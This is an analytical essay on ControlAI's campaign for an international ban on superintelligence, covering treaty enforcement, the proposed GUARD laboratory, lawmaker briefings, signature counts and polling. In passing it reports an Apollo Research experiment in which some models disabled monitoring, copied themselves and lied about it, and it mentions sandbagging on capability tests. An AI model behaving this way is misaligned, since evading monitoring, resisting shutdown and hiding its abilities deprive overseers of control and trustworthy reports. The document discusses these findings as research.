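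MIRI's lower limit of 10^24 FLOP would exclude all four models in the previous section's table, from Kimi K2 to Llama 3.1 405B. If algorithms improve threefold a year, making the limit ten times lower delays a given ability by only about two more years, since 3^2.1 is roughly 10.

### A forbidden training run in a non-member state

Suppose a state outside the treaty wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is ten times the level at which ControlAI's UK brief would require a licence. Large runs usually reach about 40% of the chips' top speed, so the state would need some 29,000 H100s, which would cost close to a billion dollars. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, the average electricity use of more than 100,000 British homes.

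The first sign would come when the state bought the chips, long before training. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a "chip directory" to track them, and Nvidia or TSMC would notice an order of this size. If the state bought through front companies, the directory might show that thousands of chips had not arrived where they should. Satellites could later photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. An engineer on the project might use the whistleblower protections that Miotti included in his treaty, but only after reaching a member country.

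The commission would have no right to inspect sites in a country that had not signed the treaty. Members' intelligence services would have to do most of the monitoring, and from outside they could not easily tell whether a data centre was carrying out a forbidden training run or running a chatbot. They might be wrong, as they were before the US and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

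If members followed the 2023 treaty, they would then report the project to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, but the US, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. Members could act without the Council by stopping exports and cutting the state off from their cloud services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would also have members deny AI chips to states outside the treaty. None of this would stop 29,000 chips that were already running. Sanctions take months or years to hurt, and the training would be over in 100 days.

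That would leave sabotage or an attack. Miotti acknowledges that countries which fail to cooperate may end up forcing one another to stop, and that forcing a nuclear power is "quite tricky". A threat might be enough to stop a small state with few allies, but members would probably have to stand by while a nuclear power continued.

Members therefore have their best chance while the state is collecting chips. Export controls are the strongest tool in the plan, but they work only if the countries that control the supply chain have joined, and only until the state can make good chips of its own. They also work less well against smaller training runs. The strictest treaties are the hardest to verify in this respect, because they forbid the smallest runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 H100s, which would fit in a university's server room and which satellites would not detect.

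### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China matter most to enforcement, and they are also the least likely to trust each other's inspectors. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN in September 2025 that "we totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control of AI, according to the World Academy of Art and Science. Two months earlier, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, sees this as an attempt to build a rival structure in which Beijing makes the rules. That is a hostile reading, but an American official who shared it would be just as suspicious of an inspectorate that China had helped to design.

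Miotti answers on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the alternatives are worse. He argues that one country cannot take over all the others without a conflict, and that a conflict between nuclear powers could mean nuclear war, so governments should try cooperation first. He points out that states have given up dangerous technologies before, citing the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty is a weak precedent because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to discover it. The case supports his demand for verification more than his optimism that states will agree.

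Whether rivalry defeats the treaty depends largely on what each government believes about superintelligence. If both are convinced that it would kill everyone, including its builders, neither gains by cheating, and the treaty only has to assure each side that the other is equally convinced. If one government thinks it could keep control, it can expect permanent military superiority from a secret project, and the other has to fear that it will start one. Miotti says that nobody wins the race except the superintelligence, but a leader who doubts this will see the treaty as a chance for the other side to get ahead. Better inspections make cheating harder, but they cannot settle whether superintelligence could be controlled.

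A treaty that demands less at the start might be easier to sign. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes one, set out in a review by Scholefield and colleagues, under which countries would pause AI only when their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Like ControlAI's treaty, it needs both the US and China. Its attraction is that governments would give up nothing on the day they signed. But the institutes would need tests good enough to show the danger in time, and they would have to announce it when the leading country had most to lose by stopping.

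Countries without leading AI companies face a different choice. The podcast's interviewer asked why Nigeria should join if its economy might grow faster outside. Miotti replied that Nigeria would share in GUARD's discoveries. The interviewer still had doubts, because a discovery that helps cure a disease may also help someone design one, and GUARD might withhold it. Miotti accepted that some results would go only to member governments. Nigeria would therefore give up a freedom now for benefits whose size and timing others would decide.

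### GUARD's monopoly and the science of intelligence

A single laboratory with the world's most advanced AI would be extremely powerful. Miotti does not dispute this, and says the technology concentrates power by default, whoever controls it. He sees GUARD as a way to commit its members to sharing the gains before one company or country takes them for itself. Whether members could trust that commitment would depend on who appointed GUARD's directors and what stopped the host country from sending in troops. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral location such as Singapore, computers cut off from the internet, and prison for scientists who revealed secrets. They acknowledged that one centralised laboratory might progress more slowly than several independent ones, and considered a network of fewer than ten, which would be harder to secure.

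Their paper also raises a more technical worry. GUARD would look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models that are easier to understand. If those methods leaked, someone could use them to make the largest models far more capable. GUARD's safety research could therefore weaken the compute limits that protect its monopoly, and it would have to keep secrets even from scientists in member countries.

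In Phase 2 people would build what ControlAI calls transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy but short of superintelligence and still a tool under human control. The MAGIC paper describes how a laboratory might build it. The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them safe, for instance with Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation. They would build a slightly more capable model only after proving the current one safe, and would stop if they could not. The first products would be narrow systems for science and medicine. AI that automated much of ordinary work would come later.

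All of this requires what Miotti calls a science of intelligence. It would have to supply the missing measure of general intelligence, so that engineers could stop well short of the level at which a system might overpower people. It would also have to supply a theory that predicts a model's abilities before anyone trains it. Engineers could then specify what a system must never do and prove that it would not do it, as they already do for some software in military helicopters. Miotti thinks a proof that covers only the most important parts, under stated limits on computing power and internet access, would be a start.

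Miotti would begin with tests that compare AI with people on real jobs, such as how much of a salesperson's work a model can do. Most AI tests only compare models with each other. Under the plan, if one of the new tests showed that a model outperformed human remote workers, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little computing power had gone into it. This would cover some of the efficient models that the thresholds miss, but only after they had been built.

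The interviewer doubted that science had to come first, since people built steam engines before they had a theory of heat and learned from the ones that failed. Miotti answered that humanity can survive an exploding factory and try again, but might not survive its first mistake with superintelligence. His argument is persuasive about superintelligence, but less helpful for judging how much theory would be enough, because theories also fail. American physicists understood nuclear reactions well in 1954, when their Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted. The plan also doesn't address what to do if the science of intelligence turns out to be impossible or takes 60 years. Members would then have to extend the ban for decades while GUARD kept working, and nobody would be able to tell exactly how close GUARD's own systems were to the limit.

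### The missing route to a treaty

In June 2025 Apart Research, a non-profit that organises short research competitions, invited people to look for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, recommended changes and concluded that even with them the plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, but would at least leave the world better prepared. A reviewer praised the entry for pointing out the danger of sandbagging, when a model performs worse on a test than it could, and for noting that the treaty described in Phase 0 lacks incentives to join.

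A short competition is a modest test of a global plan, but both criticisms point to real gaps. Sandbagging would undermine the comparison with remote workers, because a model that hid its abilities would seem less capable than the people it could replace. The incentive problem comes from the order of the phases. Countries are supposed to adopt Phase 0's restrictions immediately, but GUARD's benefits arrive in Phase 1, after enough countries have agreed to create it. The first countries to act would bear the burden of the restrictions alone, with no promise that the rest would follow.

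Hausenloy and colleagues said they did not address whether a moratorium was politically feasible. In *Taking control*, Miotti wrote that an adequate result from the Bletchley summit required governments to agree that continued development of the most advanced AI carried a risk of extinction and that they had to limit it. The summit did not reach that agreement. In the podcast a year later, he said that when major governments, especially the American one, decide to do something, it generally gets done. That may be true, but it leaves out how they come to decide. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* soon, and offers it as a goal to approach in stages.

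Smaller countries could complete some of those stages without waiting for the United States and China. Two of them could bring a treaty like Miotti's into force, and if one were the Netherlands, it could use its control over ASML's exports as leverage. Britain has less leverage, but it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, a respected testing institute in AISI, and a prime minister who can raise the subject with other leaders, as Burnham has since done with his proposals for the G20. A British government would first have to want to pursue this, and in late 2024 ControlAI set out to persuade the people who could press the government to act.

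## Briefing lawmakers one by one and asking them to sign

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) has two steps. The first is to write policies against superintelligence and its precursors, which the group had largely done in *A Narrow Path* and its national briefs. The second is to inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. ControlAI invites other organisations and private citizens to do the same in their own countries without joining ControlAI. The group readily calls the plan obvious, and considers it "a massive failure of civic engagement" that nobody had really tried it.

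In February 2024, before ControlAI's campaign, a House of Lords committee published an inquiry into large language models that judged existential risk very unlikely to materialise within ten years. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, was already asking its supporters to write to their MPs. Going from office to office and asking each member to sign a statement seems to have been new. In a study on the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author looked for sitting legislators anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began. They found one, the US congressman Ted Lieu, but warn that they did not search every legislature. They both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft before publication.

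### The quarrel with the insiders

Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture, devised the plan. *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them to act. In his experience persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers already want to stay alive and most have never heard that AI might kill them. He thinks most AI policy organisations treat persuasion as the difficult part and therefore worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Before the campaign, he writes, experts warned that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction and advised ControlAI to raise current problems instead.

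Alfour blames this caution on a set of incentives that he calls the Spectre. A donor who fears extinction can invest in Anthropic, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible, but together they leave lawmakers uninformed. He also thinks that someone who believes AI could kill everyone and hides this from a lawmaker is being dishonest, even if the tactic works.

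People who prefer to work quietly can reply, first, that access matters more than numbers. Ministers and their officials write government bills, and a trusted adviser may change a policy that a hundred backbenchers could only complain about. AISI's founding supports this view, since Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and by November his government had set up the institute without any campaign among backbenchers. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but the EA Forum study found only about one documented meeting between the group and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against at least 530 for the AI industry. The study presents these figures as evidence of how well-resourced the industry is, but they are also evidence that ControlAI was mostly talking to people who do not make the decisions.

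The second concern is credibility. An official who thinks extinction is far-fetched may stop listening to an adviser who brings it up, and the adviser can then no longer help improve more modest rules on testing or security. The third concern is that a public campaign can polarise an issue. If one party adopts the cause, its rivals have a reason to oppose it, and companies that would have accepted a quiet compromise start to organise against it.

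ControlAI's leaders do not expect this to happen with extinction. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that almost nobody wants to die, so the usual conflict between interest groups barely arises. They accept that a government will ignore a demand from only one small faction. Their argument works for people who already believe in the danger, but someone who thinks extinction very improbable sees mainly the drawbacks of preventing it, and investors with billions at stake have reasons to encourage that view. ControlAI's own staff point out that technology companies and investors are putting up to $200 million into American election campaigns to defend AI development.

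A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objects that people have already tried telling elites about the danger, with disastrous results. OpenAI is the obvious example. Its founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had both described superhuman AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and they responded by starting a company to build it. Backbenchers can't do that, but a government might decide that it should own something so powerful.

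In the comments on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, a critic accepts that advice to campaign about deepfakes was probably bad, but thinks it is still unclear whether asking for a moratorium achieves more than winning AISI a larger budget or improving the tests it runs. That seems right. The signatures disprove the prediction that lawmakers would never sign a text about extinction, but they can't show that private advice works less well. The two approaches can also help each other, since a government official may find it easier to propose a strict rule when 100 lawmakers have asked for one.

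### One lawmaker's path through the funnel

ControlAI borrowed the idea of a funnel from sales, where a company counts how many people remain at each step between first contact and purchase. ControlAI's steps are a cold email, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and an action in Parliament.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, had no contacts in Parliament when she started. She first looked for members with an interest in AI, which was slow, and found that unsolicited emails to everyone else worked better than she had expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), she estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. A typical backbencher might have tried ChatGPT for a speech and thought little more about the technology.

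The backbencher ignores the first email and probably the second. García Martínez keeps writing, because a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox when the member has a free moment. She says nobody has been angry about the repeated emails and some people have thanked her. Eventually the backbencher accepts a 45-minute briefing, and two ControlAI staff arrive.

The briefings begin with the 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez starts there because lawmakers would ask her for proof if she said on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. Once they have read the names, she can discuss with them why these people are worried. Some lawmakers suspect company bosses of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors.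 She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees of AI companies risked losing shares worth millions by criticising the companies.

The staff then explain that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that a neural network acquires its abilities from data and nobody can read its parameters as they would read code. García Martínez often supports this with an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Its researchers gave several models a goal, told them to pursue it above everything else, and let them discover that their developers meant to interfere. Some models tried to switch off monitoring or copy themselves to another computer, and some lied about it afterwards. She likes to show lawmakers an article in The Times with a headline about ChatGPT trying to stop its own shutdown. The headline leaves out the instruction to put the goal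 first, although a few models behaved this way without it.

The last main argument compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Companies have to show that those products are safe before the public uses them. Since AI is comparably risky, the argument goes, AI companies should have to do the same. This is a good argument for regulation, but a strict demand for proof would stop companies from building large general models, because nobody can calculate their safety the way an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. The backbencher may therefore accept most of the reasoning for a ban while thinking that she has agreed to ordinary product safety.

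The lawmaker has also heard from only one side. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses fears of extinction, and a lawmaker who sees only the signatories' names will overestimate how much experts agree. But García Martínez says several MPs and their staff told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

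At the end of the meeting, the staff ask the backbencher to support the campaign statement and ask whether a colleague might want a briefing too. If she agrees to support it, she emails her consent and ControlAI puts her name and photograph on its website. ControlAI then asks her for a speech, article or interview. Miotti and colleagues count a public declaration only if it comes after a briefing and mentions either extinction from AI or the prevention of superintelligence. They had counted 21 in the UK when the campaign had 120 supporters. Even if each declaration came from a different supporter, only about one in six supporters had made one.

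Very few lawmakers go well beyond signing. The clearest example is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed the statement, tabled the shutdown amendment in March 2026 and then introduced the superintelligence bill. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Another example is Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and former MP. In July 2026, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* described her as leading the push in London through ControlAI.

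### What the staff learned

By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her second set of lessons, is partly about stubbornness. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". At times she believed them. She now asks how many people a piece of advice comes from, and requires much more evidence to change a message she considers essential than to change a detail.

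She also learned to mention possible actions earlier, after one lawmaker stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. People can be very aware of a problem and still not know how to help. She avoids jargon and keeps her main points short because lawmakers who sign will have to defend the decision to constituents in their own words.

Some resistance came from lawmakers' unstated assumptions. One lawmaker said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez asked whether boards always prevent harm. Others thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, but it only needs to work out that deception serves its goal. Fatalistic lawmakers pointed out that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez replied that this was a reason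 to act before companies release a technology, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards.

García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party affected the meetings less than she had expected. A background in computing, or experience of other problems that require cooperation, such as climate change, mattered more. She insists on telling every party the same thing, partly because members compare what they have been told. She was once dismayed when a colleague accepted an MP's offer to queue for coffee, which used up five minutes of a short meeting. The colleague explained that an MP will not trust people who deliver their talking points and leave.

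These observations come from a campaigner describing her own campaign. Parliamentarians are polite and rarely call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges their interest by what they do next, such as signing or introducing a colleague, which is a better test than compliments. But nobody has interviewed the lawmakers who declined to sign, so it is unclear whether they doubted the danger, disliked the remedy or were too busy.

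### What the statement says

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has four sentences. In the first, the signatory notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This accurately reports other people's opinion, so a lawmaker could sign it while privately disagreeing with that opinion, though most readers will reasonably assume that the signatory takes the risk seriously.

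The second sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for helping to "boost growth, innovation, and public services". This is politically useful for a Labour MP, since the government mainly hopes AI will bring growth. The sentence also repeats the plan's distinction between narrow and general systems, but leaves out the general chatbots that most people use.

The third is the strongest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Here signatories make the claim in their own voice, and they say "would" where many worried scientists would say "could". They do not say how security would suffer or how badly, so a peer who expects superintelligence to help terrorists and an MP who expects it to kill everyone can both agree. They also do not define superintelligence, say when it might arrive, or claim that it is impossible to control.

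Anyone who takes the third sentence literally has a good reason to want a ban, because few people would license something they were certain would compromise global security. But signatories ask for less in the fourth sentence, which states that the UK can secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks by delivering the promised binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise, so Conservative and Green signatories are asking the government to keep another party's promise. A law that only required testing would meet this request, even if companies could build superintelligence afterwards. The sentence also omits that a British law would not bind a laboratory in California or Beijing.

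Signatories have publicly agreed that superintelligence would threaten security and that the UK should regulate the most powerful AI by law, but they have not promised to support a prohibition, any of the licences in *A Narrow Path*, a treaty, or a particular vote. The statement has no standing in Parliament, and signatories can ask ControlAI to remove their names. Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* overstates the signatories' agreement. It presents the coalition as wanting an independent watchdog, minimum safety testing and international tripwires or a pause on superintelligence, none of which is in the statement.

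ControlAI is open about wanting more than signatures. García Martínez describes the statement as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition, after which her team could focus on the case for prohibition. Miotti and colleagues chose it because it gave them a number to increase and because each signature makes the next one easier to get. They want to create common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers know about the danger and also know that their colleagues know. An MP who has worried privately for a year may speak up after seeing 40 familiar names on a list.

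They are also proud that they can tell a new graduate to increase the number of signatures. That is a risk as well as a strength, because every signature counts equally. A member of the Welsh parliament counts as much as the chair of a Commons committee, though only the chair can vote on a bill at Westminster. Staff can raise the total most easily by approaching the people with the least to lose from signing, who often have the least influence on the government. The separate count of public declarations partly corrects for this.

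A commenter under *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* distinguishes between "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, and real ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. He thinks attention and information may be enough to get the first, but that lawmakers have to be convinced before they do the second. "Fake" is too harsh, because signing a statement about extinction carried some risk of ridicule, especially for the first few people. But the commenter identifies a weakness in Alfour's claim that persuasion is easy. About half of the people ControlAI briefs do not sign even this undemanding statement.

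### The signatories and their reasons

The signatories don't all want the same thing. When the campaign passed 100 supporters, some of them explained their views to the Guardian. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, compared superintelligence with the arrival of nuclear weapons and argued that only international cooperation could prevent a reckless race. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, wanted Britain to champion an international prohibition until people know how to control the technology. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative former AI minister, preferred global rules requiring a model's maker to show, once the model reached a certain power, that it had been tested and had an off switch. Steven Croft, who signed as Bishop of Oxford, asked for a watchdog and minimum testing standards, and he mentioned mental health and the environment as well as the dangers of uncontrolled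 AI. Of these four, only Goldsmith clearly asked for what ControlAI wants.

The copy of ControlAI's list from 16 May 2026 contains 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, or 120 people in all, counting the MP Kim Johnson once although she appears twice. The MPs are less evenly spread across parties than "cross-party" suggests, based on the party for which each won their seat in 2024.

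| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 2 | 1 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

The five smallest parties in the table won 20 seats, and 15 of their MPs signed. The three largest won 604 seats, and 29 of their MPs signed, or about 5%. No MP from Reform UK signed, although the party led opinion polls for much of 2025. Conservatives are much better represented among signatories in the Lords, where they make up more than 15 of the 44. Peers have no constituents and little to fear from party managers, which may explain the difference. Party matters a good deal more to the decision to sign than to the briefings themselves, which may well feel much the same whatever the lawmaker's party,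 as García Martínez says.

It is also unclear how much the signatories care about the subject. In February 2026 the critic commenting under *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted 35 MPs among them and looked up what five had said about AI. He found one speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. For the other four he found nothing, or only remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate. He also pointed to a motion about the dangers of chatbots to children, which 33 MPs had signed that month, and concluded that a few dozen signatures on a text critical of AI are not hard to get. Five MPs are a tiny sample, and an MP who is concerned about chatbots may not be willing to mention extinction. Still, his search is more informative than the number of signatures, because a government will worry more about five MPs who raise the subject every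 week than about 40 who signed once.

### The count over time

ControlAI had no signatories in early December 2024 and more than 20 within three months of starting. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported more than 100 on 9 December 2025, and Friedman's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (2025) confirms that the campaign passed 100 that week. It had 112 by February 2026. The EA Forum study gives 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The most recent figure, from ControlAI's home page in August 2026, was "more than 125".

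The public list of 16 May has 120 names, five fewer than the total from 11 days earlier, so readers can verify only those 120. All five missing names are Westminster signatories, of whom the list has 88 instead of 93. ControlAI may have been slow to update the page, or some supporters may not have wanted to appear on it. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, so some of the devolved signatories may no longer hold seats.

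García Martínez says that the first signature was the hardest to get, that the number rose steadily with each briefing from about ten to 40 or 50, and that the campaign then spread with less effort as supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents sent emails. The figures fit this account until the end of 2025. Her first 70 or so briefings, up to May 2025, produced about 25 signatures, and the total then rose to 100 in under seven months, or roughly 11 a month. Over the next five months the campaign gained only about five a month, and between May and August it gained so few that ControlAI kept using the same round number. When she wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", this was no longer true of signatures, though it may be true of debates and questions in Parliament. The staff had started to work on amendments and a bill, and they had probably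 reached most of the lawmakers who were easy to recruit.

The campaign's calculated pace depends on the starting date. The study on the EA Forum dates the first cold emails to December 2024 and calculates a rate of about 94 signatories a year. García Martínez says the team began briefing parliamentarians and asking for support in September 2024, and began doing so systematically in November. Counting from September gives a rate of about 75 a year. The study also puts the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, without the 279 members that the devolved legislatures had at the time. Including those members lowers the share to a little over 7%.

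### The conversion rate

ControlAI says that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to sign. The EA Forum study gives the exact rate as 48.5%, and says that the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". These two statements do not fit together:

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures, which leaves 125 − 78 = 47.

Most of the gap comes from how the study defines the rate. It covers only people who did not support the campaign before their meeting, so it leaves out those who signed by email without a meeting and those who agreed to sign before the meeting began. The 47 therefore probably signed without needing a briefing to persuade them. The study attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, but nobody has documented how the other 40 or so people came to sign.

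Some of the 160 meetings were follow-ups or were with staffers only, but counting people instead of meetings gives a similar answer. Up to February 2026, García Martínez had briefed 126 parliamentarians in person. If 48.5% of them signed, that accounts for 61 of the campaign's 112 signatures at the time. Subtracting the signatures that came from constituents' emails reduces the remaining 51 to between 41 and 46. Devolved members made up 22% of her 140 first briefings, or about 31 people. If half of them had signed, there would be 15 or 16 signatures, but 32 devolved members had signed by May. Either devolved members were much more willing to sign than everyone else, or about half of those 32 signed without a briefing.

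ControlAI's claim about its briefings may therefore be accurate, but the briefings account for only about 55–60% of the signatures. The other signatories might have followed a colleague's recommendation or a staffer's advice, or quickly replied to the first email. If colleagues recruited most of them, support spread through personal networks, as García Martínez describes. Several dozen signatories may know little more about superintelligence than what they read in the statement if most of this group just answered an email. ControlAI could settle this by publishing how each signatory came to sign.

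The signing rate has risen from one in three in May 2025. If 48.5% applies to all 140 first briefings, they produced about 68 signatures. The first 70 had produced about 23, so the next 70 would have produced about 45, a rate of 64%. By then the staff had improved with practice and could show lawmakers a long list of colleagues who had signed. But they were also meeting more people through introductions from supporters, who were likely to suggest sympathetic colleagues. And a lawmaker briefed in the spring who signed in the autumn would raise the overall rate even if later briefings went no better.

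One reader of Alfour's essay asked whether ten times the staff could win over 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons. The conversion rate doesn't show this, because it covers only people who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI has not published how many lawmakers it emailed or how many never replied. If it has already contacted every MP, as its wish to inform everyone suggests, most of the 606 who were not on the May list have either declined or ignored it. More briefing staff would then help only if those MPs started answering.

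## Polls, constituents' emails and online videos

ControlAI also tries to reach lawmakers through the public, because an MP who ignores a campaign group's emails may still answer a constituent. It commissions opinion polls, makes it easy for people to write to their representatives, and works with YouTube creators whose audiences are far larger than its own.

### What the polls asked

In February 2025, when 16 lawmakers had signed the campaign statement, ControlAI shared a new poll with TIME magazine. YouGov had surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January and weighted the results to represent UK adults. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" models and only 9% trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation. The table adds figures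 from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove a system safe before release | 87% |
| AISI must test advanced models | 82% |
| Government monitors large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Make AISI a regulator | 74% |
| License the development of advanced AI | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
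| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The proposals closely follow *A Narrow Path* and include three of its four prohibitions. Miotti told TIME that the public wanted Labour to keep its promises, which was a fair reading of the figures on testing and regulation. The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular proposal in the table, with support 27 points lower than for requiring proof of safety. Few respondents probably considered that strictly requiring such proof might have much the same effect as a ban.

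For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 60% is only about two points either way, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Neither TIME nor ControlAI's summary gives the exact questions or the share of people who opposed each proposal. According to the summary, 73% favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping it or only slowing it down. ControlAI also writes that people preferred a government framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current "unregulated approach". If YouGov's question used similar wording, it was predictable that people would prefer the framework.

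An earlier YouGov poll for ControlAI, from 18 and 19 October 2023, suggests how much wording can matter. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, but only 57% wanted to slow the increase in AI capabilities, while 24% opposed this. The two aims are very similar, but the one that mentions superhuman abilities got 17 points more support. Voters backed every regulation the poll proposed. For example, 74% wanted companies to register large training runs, and 18% didn't know. ControlAI treats the low number of "don't knows" on such a technical question as a sign of real support. It is at least as likely that many people didn't know what a training run was and agreed because registering it sounded prudent.

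The polls suggest that most British adults like the idea of strict rules on AI, and that a majority will accept a ban on smarter-than-human AI when a pollster proposes one. The published results don't show whether they would still accept it if it meant slower growth or later medical treatments. They also give little indication of how much people care, and a voter who favours a ban in a survey may never mention it to her MP. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is more believable because the foundation would have preferred the opposite result.

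### What independent surveys found

An independent survey also found public support for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed more than 3,500 UK residents. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of seriously harmful products. NatCen, a social research organisation, collected the answers in October and November 2024 from people it had recruited through random sampling, which is a better method than YouGov's use of a volunteer panel.

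Two surveys from December 2025 gave similar results. The Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, 78% wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers, close to the 74% in ControlAI's poll. These figures concern regulation, so they do not confirm the finding that 60% would ban smarter-than-human AI. They also suggest that the public would support a new law without hearing about extinction. In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that AI should be "safe before sale", much as ControlAI's staff do when they compare AI with medicines and aircraft.

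Voters' opinions explain little about which MPs sign. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 69% of people who voted to leave the EU supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, compared with 60% of those who voted to remain. All four MPs elected for the Greens in 2024 are on ControlAI's list and no Reform MP is, although Diffusion.Au presents AI as an issue that unites Reform and Green voters.

### Emails from constituents

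ControlAI's newsletter prompts readers to write to their MPs, and its home page has a button marked "Contact your representative". Tools of this kind usually ask for a postcode, look up the MP and open a draft message that the sender can edit. The postcode matters because MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents, and their offices often set aside messages from anyone else. The tool does little to recruit peers, who have no constituents.

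lgonza and a co-author, in their study of the campaign, reported in May 2026 that the mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter were in the UK and the rest in the US. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which the study credits with roughly five to ten signatures:

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 and 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 emails per signature.

By comparison, ControlAI's briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. Emails can still be worthwhile because they cost the group almost nothing once the tool exists, but they account for only 4–8% of the 125 signatures. ControlAI says on its home page that lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". The number of messages is accurate, but they appear to have played only a small part.

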